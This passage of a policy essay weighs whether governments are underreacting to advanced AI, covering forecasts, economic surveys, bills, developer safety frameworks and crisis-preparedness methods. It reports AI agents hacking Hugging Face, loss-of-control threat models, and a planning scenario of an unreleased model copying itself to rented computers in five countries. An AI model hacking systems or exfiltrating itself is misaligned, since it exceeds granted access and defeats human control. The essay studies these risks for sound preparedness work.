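| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly close, but they were easier to make than the table suggests, because while the survey was open OpenAI announced a model that scored 24% on FrontierMath. The forecasters were volunteers who came mainly from a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their accuracy on test scores shows that somebody could have told a government what was coming, but it doesn't show that governments believed such forecasts. Even this group underestimated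 revenue by almost half, and it expected far more public concern than there was.

Surveys of AI researchers have also moved towards earlier dates. The latest large survey gives a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, compared with 2060 in a survey one year earlier, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked.

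A forecaster who knows that next year's estimate will be earlier should move the estimate now, so repeated shifts in one direction suggest that people are revising too slowly. But one large shift could be a fair response to ChatGPT. The exact dates are not very reliable, since rewording the question can move them by 10 to 15 years.

By late 2026 AI had overtaken many of these tests. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI can't yet build its own successor without people, but may be able to soon.

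### Do economists expect too little?

People can expect great progress in AI without expecting it to change much else. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability.

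The economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14% on average. If it happened, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.3% a year in 2025–29 and 3.5% a year in 2045–49, compared with 2.5% in both periods without any assumption about AI. The AI specialists expected 5.3% in the later period under the same scenario.

The low figures could come from anchoring (staying too close to a familiar number) or from sound economic reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, power stations and data centres take years to build, and the population is ageing. No developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

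A rough calculation helps to test this. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% until 2050 would make the economy about 25% larger. Suppose that every kind of task is necessary, that AI takes over a share s of the work for free, and that the people who did it move to the rest. Output then rises to

1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. A gain of 25% requires s to be only 20%, although AI in the rapid scenario is capable of most work.

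The economists' caution seems right for 2025–29, because the scenario describes what AI can do by the end of that period and businesses would need time to use it. For 2045–49, it looks more like anchoring. Companies would have had at least 15 years to adopt the technology by then, so for the cautious forecasts to be right, laws, shortages and customers' preferences would probably have to keep AI out of most of the work it could do. That is possible, and growth might also be slower if many people stopped working altogether. American output per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for over a century, through several technologies that people expected to change everything, although none of them could do scientific research.

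The economists were less certain than the median suggests, and their typical range for 2045–49 ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better tests of AI will not settle most of the argument. The sample may not represent the profession well, since only two of the 69 came from the survey's list of well-known economists.

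### Who is warning

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Within two weeks UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on the world to take the warnings seriously, as Fisher and Severini recount.

The warnings became more urgent in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of loss of control over AI systems, their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His main example was the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's AI agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

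Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Dario Amodei's "AI slowdown" essay, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and the White House objected, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). The same week, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Reuters that no government was ready (Geo News, *Govts worldwide are way behind, says Bill Gates*, 2026).

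Many of the people who forecast rapid AI progress make money from AI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares to the public. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that some company heads want regulation to keep out new competitors. Frightening claims can also make a product sound powerful.

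These are good reasons to give a developer's warning less weight, but not to ignore it. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since warnings invite regulation and alarm customers. Warnings are more convincing when they come from people who gave something up. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. Similarly, actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of what its leaders believe than the essays it publishes.

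### What governments and companies have done

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Amodei's essay had just appeared, and two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

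On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House has since given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

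By 4 December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on the most advanced models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main difference | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised |
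| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Newly introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline only on 19 November, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, those measures would come too late for the danger he described. States have acted faster. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027.

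The European Union has delayed part of its AI Act. Duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Duties for AI inside products such as medical devices will start in August 2028, a year late. The delay is weak evidence that the EU is underreacting to advanced AI, because separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and because the technical standards for high-risk uses weren't ready.

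Part of the problem in Britain is how the government decides which risks to assess. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The paper's sources for the time limit date from 2018 and 2021. The government has since extended the limit to five years for accidents and natural hazards, but still uses two years for attacks.

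The likelihood limit shouldn't exclude AI. Even the superforecasters' 2.1% by 2100 is about 1 in 3,700 a year, far above the limit. A short horizon is a bigger obstacle, because a government can't prepare for something in two years if preparation takes five. Britain also classes AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure like an ageing population, rather than a possible sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues think this leaves only one official route for planning an emergency response to AI, a review of the government's general ability to respond to crises.

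Anthropic has taken one of the few steps by a company that required a sacrifice. It put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

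Anthropic's delay may be costly for the company and still make little difference to the world, because its research continues during the delay and much of the progress happens anyway. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

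Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. The group thinks that keeping this promise through the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by about two months. These figures come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but they suggest that slowing the use of AI in AI research matters more than starting one training run late.

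### Applying the cost rule

For AI, people dispute all four inputs to the cost rule, p × e × L > C.

Amodei's warning about the internet gives a loss but not its probability. If the loss were $300 billion and a $1 billion testing programme would prevent a tenth of it, the programme would be worth funding at any probability above about 3%.

Suppose AI might cause a much larger catastrophe, killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. If preventing each death is worth $1 million, the loss would be $800 trillion. Suppose also that worldwide testing and audits would cost $10 billion, and that a one-year worldwide pause would cost $6 trillion in lost growth and delayed medical treatments. Both costs are invented. The table shows the share of the danger each measure would have to remove to be worth its cost.

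| Probability of the catastrophe | Testing and audits | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (superforecasters) | 0.06% | 36% |
| 12% (AI experts) | 0.01% | 6% |

People who disagree strongly about the danger should still agree on testing and audits, unless they think these would achieve almost nothing. The case for a pause depends much more on how likely the danger is, and on how much safer a year's pause would make the technology.

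That last input may even be negative. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states would get ahead, and a pause that gave the lead to a less careful developer could increase the danger. Lifland wants the United States to pause soon and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Both think the danger is serious, and they disagree mainly about e.

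By this standard, governments were underreacting in December 2026 on cheap measures such as compulsory testing and plans for an AI emergency. That conclusion would hold even if the invented figures were far off. The accord and the state laws have narrowed the gap, though nobody yet knows how well they work. The calculation can't show that refusing a pause is an underreaction.

### AI as a normal technology

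Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known sceptical account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, important technologies that changed society over decades and under human control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the adoption of those products. It argues that adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a program meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program performed well in its developer's tests, but an outside test found that it missed two-thirds of cases. On this view, a high test score is weak evidence of how soon AI will do a job.

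Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to find and correct problems. They favour resilience, such as better computer security, over restricting who can build powerful AI, because they fear restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

Epoch AI found that revenue rose nearly fivefold during 2025, which counts somewhat against slow adoption. But $30 billion was still only about 0.1% of the American economy, so the evidence fits both views. Harm that doesn't depend on wide adoption is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. For example, unreleased models discovered weaknesses in encryption, which mattered even though no hospital or bank had adopted those models. Slow adoption limits the benefits of AI more reliably than the dangers, although Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen defences suits this danger well.

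The political scientists Fisher and Severini object that people who think AI will inevitably transform society rely less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how history works. For example, the writer Vernor Vinge held in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was more certain than the way it would come about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has extended the curve of growth in computing power back to the beginning of the universe. Fisher and Severini add that belief in inevitability can encourage a race, since people who think somebody will build advanced AI want to be first.

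This is a strong objection to certainty, but a weaker one to preparing for a mere possibility. It is also weaker against forecasts for next year, which people can check.

A more practical worry is that governments will write rules too hastily. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. Detailed rules written for current models may miss the dangers of later ones, and small companies may struggle to comply with them. As with the swine flu vaccine in 1976, it helps to separate steps that keep options open from steps that are hard to reverse. For example, a government can start training inspectors before it decides what they should forbid.

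### Will there be a fire alarm?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that no event will make it socially acceptable to treat advanced AI as close before it arrives. He began with an experiment in which students sat passively in a room filling with smoke. He wrote that smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but an alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it too, so people can leave without looking foolish.

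Yudkowsky thought that AI would produce many signs of progress but no clear signal to act. Experts judge how far away an achievement is partly by how hard it would be with their current tools, so it can seem distant until shortly before someone does it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also expected each new AI result to have an explanation that made it seem less important. He concluded that people waiting for a clear signal should admit that it won't come and decide what to do without it.

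Katja Grace, co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that a fire alarm is the wrong model for public discussion of AI. She doubted that fear of embarrassment explains most of the inaction. People often respond to dangers that have no alarm, as evidence builds up and they discuss it. Groups that have failed to act can also start in other ways, for instance when respected people say openly that they are worried.

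Events since then mostly support Grace on how opinion changes. ChatGPT, the 2023 statement and the incidents of 2026 each made concern about AI more respectable, and heads of leading companies now say publicly that advanced AI may be near. Yudkowsky was right that no single event would settle the question. After each one, some informed people still thought the danger was distant or exaggerated. Some legislators also disagree about the danger, and others worry about China or about the cost, so the slow passage of bills through Congress doesn't show that legislators are afraid of looking foolish.

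### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The people who warn about AI are often building it. Leo Szilard also worked on the atomic bomb he had warned about, but he was not selling shares in a company that made it. AI developers have the best evidence about their own models and can choose what to publish, so a government that distrusts them can't easily check their claims. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, had a similar advantage over its regulator. Independent inspectors would help with both the developers' financial interest and their control of the evidence, since they could confirm true warnings and expose false ones.

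Competition also puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, Anthropic has said that one company pausing alone would only change who was in front. Mengesha and colleagues note that since February 2026 Anthropic's safety policy has made any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. Anthropic nevertheless delayed its training run in November. As with CFCs, only a few companies make the most advanced AI, but they have no safer substitute to sell, and some are in China.

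The most important difference between AI and threats like ozone depletion or pandemics may be how much time there is to learn. Governments could tighten the rules on CFCs as new measurements came in, and they will have other chances to prepare for a pandemic. Nobody could use the lessons of a catastrophe that people couldn't recover from. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, their abilities could also grow a great deal between yearly reviews. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend watching several indicators continuously.

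AI may or may not develop this way. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many small failures first, and the Hugging Face incident is one that people could learn from. Waiting for better evidence makes sense if such incidents keep coming before any disaster and governments respond to them.

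## Measures that could help institutions prepare for advanced AI

A government that required AI models to be tested could still disbelieve an alarming result, fail to pass it between departments or have no plan for acting on it. Researchers have proposed remedies for each of these failures. No government has yet had to deal with advanced AI, so most of the evidence comes from other fields, such as flood relief, banking and intelligence work.

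### Scored forecasts

Officials would have better grounds for believing a warning if they could check the forecaster's record. In a scored system, forecasters give a probability for a precisely worded question, revise it regularly and receive a score when the answer arrives. The most common is the Brier score,

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. On whether AI would reach olympiad gold by 2025, the superforecasters' 2.3% earned a score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% earned 0.84. One question is poor evidence of anybody's skill, but an average over a hundred questions is hard to dismiss.

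The evidence that people can learn to forecast better is unusually good. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events, in which researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved scores by 6% to 11%. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that people forecast better in teams than alone.

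Officials may not act on better forecasts, however. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about a decade, and Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz (2022) mostly blamed bureaucratic politics for its decline. Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers neglect forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether a policy would change it.

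One recommendation is to ask forecasters conditional questions. Suppose they put the chance of a disastrous AI cyberattack next year at 10% without compulsory audits and 8% with them. An official then has the two most disputed inputs to the cost rule. The chance of an attack without audits, p, is 10%, and the share of the harm that audits would prevent, e, is a fifth.

Scoring forecasts can't settle when advanced AI will arrive, because nobody has a record of predicting an event that happens only once. People who forecast next year's test scores well may still forecast the next twenty years poorly. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 old predictions about AI, in which the experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts.

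### Protected dissent

A warning can also fail because staff are afraid to pass it on, as some were at the IMF before 2008. Organisations can appoint a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan or argue against the prevailing view. They can also set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and give certain staff the right to take warnings straight to the head of the organisation.

In an experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986), groups in which some members had to criticise the others' proposals made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups enjoyed the work more, which may explain why organisations let red teams fade away. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than one playing devil's advocate. An organisation may therefore gain more by protecting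 the dissenters it already has than by appointing a devil's advocate.

Evidence on whistleblowing comes mainly from companies. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that American firms whose staff made more reports to internal hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Well-run firms might both receive more reports and have fewer scandals, so the reporting may not explain the whole difference. Without protection, employees who speak up risk retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found that, in large corporate frauds, 82% of the named employees who exposed the fraud said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities.

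Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the company's safety policy anonymously, and many can read its unredacted risk reports, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models goes further by requiring large developers to run an anonymous channel for staff who work on serious risks, and to brief directors every quarter on what those staff report. This makes it harder for one manager to withhold a warning, as Lyman Briggs did when he kept the British reports on the atomic bomb in a safe.

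Access to senior officials doesn't guarantee that they will heed a warning, however. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own consensus. Israeli newspapers have reported that the head of the unit sent senior officials several warnings in the weeks before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified action if a specified sign appears. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that promises tighter security and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass destruction. People who disagree about whether or when the sign will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. They also decide before they know exactly who will bear the burden.

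The best evidence for planning a response in advance comes from flood relief. In 2020 the World Food Programme sent cash to poor households in Bangladesh shortly before severe floods peaked. According to the Center for Global Development, a United Nations fund had already set the money aside, officials had a list of vulnerable households, and flood forecasts determined when and where to pay. The cash arrived 100 days earlier than in previous floods, according to *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, which compares the recipients with similar households that missed out. The recipients did more than those households to prepare, including moving people and livestock to safety.

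The International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* reports on a randomised trial the organisation ran in north-east Nigeria. Households that received cash before a flood took more precautions and invested more in productive assets than households that received it after the peak. But food security improved greatly in both groups, which means that much of the benefit came from the money itself rather than its timing. Schemes that pay people before a disaster can also be too rigid. When Cyclone Freddy approached Mozambique, the charity GiveDirectly couldn't redirect its money to the worst floods because it had enrolled too few people in advance.

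Bank regulators use if-then rules too. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes one introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators score the world's largest banks on their importance to the financial system, and a high enough score automatically brings closer supervision and a requirement to hold more capital. Such rules can take effect too late. Since 1991, American regulators have had to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office found that this had not prevented large losses to the deposit insurance fund, partly because capital tends to fall only after a bank is in trouble.

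### Thresholds that AI developers can move

Twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks that rely largely on if-then commitments, some of which are vague. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model above certain thresholds without safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Amazon doesn't promise to stop developing such a model, and that "deployment" may not cover use inside the company.

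Developers have also changed their commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its threshold for a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work with a harder one to reach, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. A board member said the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. By the end of May, Anthropic had published three more versions of the policy.

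Anthropic said it made the change partly because it risked falling behind its rivals. It also said the old policy had discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also note that a footnote in the old policy had already allowed Anthropic to relax its standards if competitors did not match them.

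*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive frameworks from seven developers to measure how common such changes are. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

Many changes were also hard to notice. When developers published an account of a revision, it omitted 30% of the changes and gave only the general type of another 34%. Developers were more open about strengthening a commitment than about weakening one. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that substantially sped up research included a number, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024, which the company removed while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. Zhu coded the changes with the help of AI models and no second person checked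 the coding, though the texts are public. Zhu recommends that the law require developers to list every change and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker.

The flood schemes worked better than these frameworks because a river forecast triggered the payments, and the paying agency had no reason to want the forecast understated. An AI developer chooses its own threshold, runs the test and is worse off if its model crosses the threshold. A regulator that set the thresholds and hired independent testers would remove most of this conflict of interest.

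Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic responses because people can't foresee the circumstances in which a model will reach a threshold. AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. The researchers prefer signs that trigger a fresh assessment, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. That assessment could continue indefinitely, as with TEPCO's request for further study of its tsunami estimate, so a commitment to reassess should include a deadline for a decision.

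### Capability-based planning

A government can also prepare by working out what it would need to be able to do, without settling how likely each danger is. Armed forces and emergency planners have worked this way for decades, and in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to AI.

One method for choosing crisis scenarios starts with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each kind, planners choose three yes-or-no features and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features are whether a few actors or many have the technology, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. This produces a varied set without requiring planners to pick the most likely scenarios. An older American set was unbalanced, with terrorism in 12 of its 15 scenarios.

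The next step is a list of 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing the spread of a model through computing services. For every scenario, a rater asks whether each capability is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores how well it would work and how much harm it would do.

One of their examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. Suppose the copying starts on Monday, a cloud company notices a strange account on Wednesday, and copies are running in five countries by Friday. (The dates and ratings are only illustrations.) The capability being rated is the government's ability to order cloud companies to switch off machines. The government needs it on Monday but doesn't know that until Wednesday, when an order could still reach every copy, so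 the rater judges the capability as of Wednesday. The order would probably be very effective and have no substitute, though it would inconvenience other customers.

The order would be much less useful by Friday, so the government has about two days to find out which agency is in charge, what law lets it give the order and whom to call at the cloud company. If it couldn't do that from scratch, it should prepare now by naming the agency, drafting the order and agreeing on procedures with other countries. Much of this work would also help if a criminal had stolen the model.

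Finally, the planners choose a rule for setting priorities. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. A rule that counted only capabilities able to change the outcome of a crisis favoured containing deployed models, which could do so in 32% of scenarios, compared with 4% for mobilising institutions. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities it rated had no substitute. If that is right, a government with most of the capabilities could still fail completely.

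These results are very tentative, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each. The choice of scenarios also affects the ranking, even when nobody assigns probabilities to them. Mengesha and colleagues show that governments can use the method, but they offer no comparison showing that it helps governments handle crises better. They also don't say when to fund each capability, so a ministry could finish the exercise with no money for the capabilities it identified.

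### Exercises that lead to repairs

Exercises reveal gaps in plans and let people practise new routines. For example, an exercise might show that staff following a plan to switch off computers can't reach the right official at night. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend exercises for AI crises, including practice in explaining a crisis to the public.

Rehearsal helps with emergencies that happen often. Timothy Draycott and colleagues (2008) studied a hospital in Bristol, England, that trained all its maternity staff to free babies whose shoulders get stuck during birth. After the training, the share of these babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%, though other improvements made over the same period may have contributed. Elena Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on exercises for rarer health emergencies. Participants felt better prepared and the exercises exposed weaknesses,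 but the review found little evidence about performance in real emergencies.

Exercises most often fail because nobody acts on the findings, as happened with several recommendations from Britain's Exercise Cygnus. In July 2004, American officials rehearsed their response to a fictional hurricane that flooded New Orleans. A shortage of money delayed the follow-up work, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months after the exercise.

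Each finding should have an owner, a deadline and a budget, and someone outside the department should check that the work is finished. The owner should be a post rather than a named person, because officials change jobs. No study has established how much naming an owner helps, but it takes almost no effort.

### Standing budgets and emergency powers

Preparation is easier to sustain when it doesn't have to compete for money every year. Governments and aid agencies had $248 million in pre-agreed finance available for acting ahead of disasters in 2024, according to the Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works*. The Bangladesh scheme depended on such money. Without it, even a perfect flood forecast would have led only to an appeal for donations. For AI, a standing budget could pay for model testers and an emergency team over several years. But a fixed budget can keep paying for the wrong thing,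 so institutions should review it every few years and be able to end it.

Officials need legal authority to act, as well as money. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare legal powers to demand data from companies and temporarily restrict AI systems. These powers would take effect under conditions set in advance and remain subject to court review and public scrutiny.

Evidence from natural disasters is a reason for caution about giving governments emergency powers. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022) compared countries' constitutions and found that more people died in disasters of similar severity where emergency rules gave the executive more advantages. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries with such rules may also differ in other ways, so the finding doesn't prove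 that the rules cause deaths.

Expiry dates on government powers help only if renewal is difficult. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended after two years, as planned. But Congress made most of the expiring surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act permanent in 2006, and American presidents have renewed a national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A power over AI companies should end unless legislators review how the government has used it and then vote to keep it.

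### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rivalry between the United States and China makes a strong global agreement on AI nearly impossible at present. A crisis could change that, but officials would then have very little time to negotiate. They propose that governments draft agreements now, in separate parts that officials could combine to suit the crisis, and leave the hardest enforcement questions until adoption. The drafts would set red lines, such as help with designing biological weapons, that trigger reporting or other action when crossed.

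The main precedent cited for drafting agreements in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, gases that had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. American officials had a full draft ready years before other governments were willing to accept it. The case shows that a draft can save time once politics changes, but it isn't evidence that a draft works in an emergency, because no sudden crisis led to the amendment.

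Three recent crises led to different amounts of reform. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments strengthened bank rules quickly because all the major economies were suffering, experts broadly agreed on how the panic had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. In 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reformed its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally. Covid-19 did far more damage than WannaCry but led only to weak international rules, because governments argued about its origin, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines.

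These three cases suggest that a crisis needs more than severity to produce good rules, though they were hand-picked and can't establish when a crisis does so. An AI crisis might resemble Covid-19 more than the banking panic. If power stations failed, investigators might need weeks to learn whether the cause was an AI system, a criminal using one or an ordinary fault, and governments could meanwhile blame each other.

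### Can preparation wait for a crisis?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that some preparation has to come before rapid progress begins. They think AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Governments took almost three and a half years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement. If technology advanced ten times faster, talks of that length would span about 34 years' worth of technological change at the historical pace.

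Some preparation can wait. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much better. But training officials and building institutions takes years, and other opportunities may disappear. The United States and China don't yet know which of them will lead in advanced AI, so both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and wealth to a 20% chance of all of it. For example, if the value of resources rises with their square root, and having everything is worth 1, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. They would need to agree to share before one country is clearly ahead, because the leader would then have no reason to.

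This argument is strongest for limits on power, because a winner would have no reason to accept them later. It is weaker as a practical plan, because a country that became overwhelmingly powerful could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that the bargain is possible in principle. The argument also assumes that progress will be extremely fast. If AI spreads slowly, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, governments will have time to learn from several smaller crises.

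The two positions overlap. Wilkinson and colleagues call relying on a crisis second-best, and in their own cases, countries that had built institutions beforehand did better. Governments can draft agreements and train inspectors now, then use a crisis to win support for measures that voters and rivals currently reject. They shouldn't wait for a crisis before trying to prevent outcomes that would be impossible to undo, such as one company or country gaining control over everyone else.

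### Steps that pay off early or late

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to favour steps that are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The table gives invented net benefits for three policies.

| Policy | Advanced AI arrives early | Advanced AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme of strict rules | 100 | −40 |
| Permanent staff who can test models | 40 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

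If s is the probability that advanced AI arrives early, the crash programme is worth 140s − 40 on average and the permanent testing staff 30s + 10. The crash programme is better only if s is above about 45%. A minister who thinks the chance is 5% and one who thinks it is 40% should therefore both hire the permanent staff, even though they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive.

This works only for steps that are useful in both cases. Sarma and colleagues suggest technical expertise, independent tests, systems for tracking progress and forums for international talks. They would base security rules on what models can do, even before release. Help for workers could wait for actual job losses, provided that governments have already built the systems to deliver it. The researchers also acknowledge that many of these investments would take too long to help if advanced AI arrived within one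 to four years. In that case, naming a lead agency this month may help more than founding an excellent institute that opens in 2030.

### What the measures could cost

Every warning trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 is truly dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 2% of safe ones. About 96% of its alarms will be false. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises from about 4% to 67%. A sensible rule would therefore be to respond to the first alarm with a brief delay and more testing, and to keep drastic measures for confirmed alarms.

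Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests of AI often become too easy within two years, so a law tied to one test would soon cover nearly every model or none that mattered. Bad rules can also prevent useful research, and no one can measure how much. Legislators can reduce these problems by requiring testing in the law and letting a regulator update the details on a fixed schedule.

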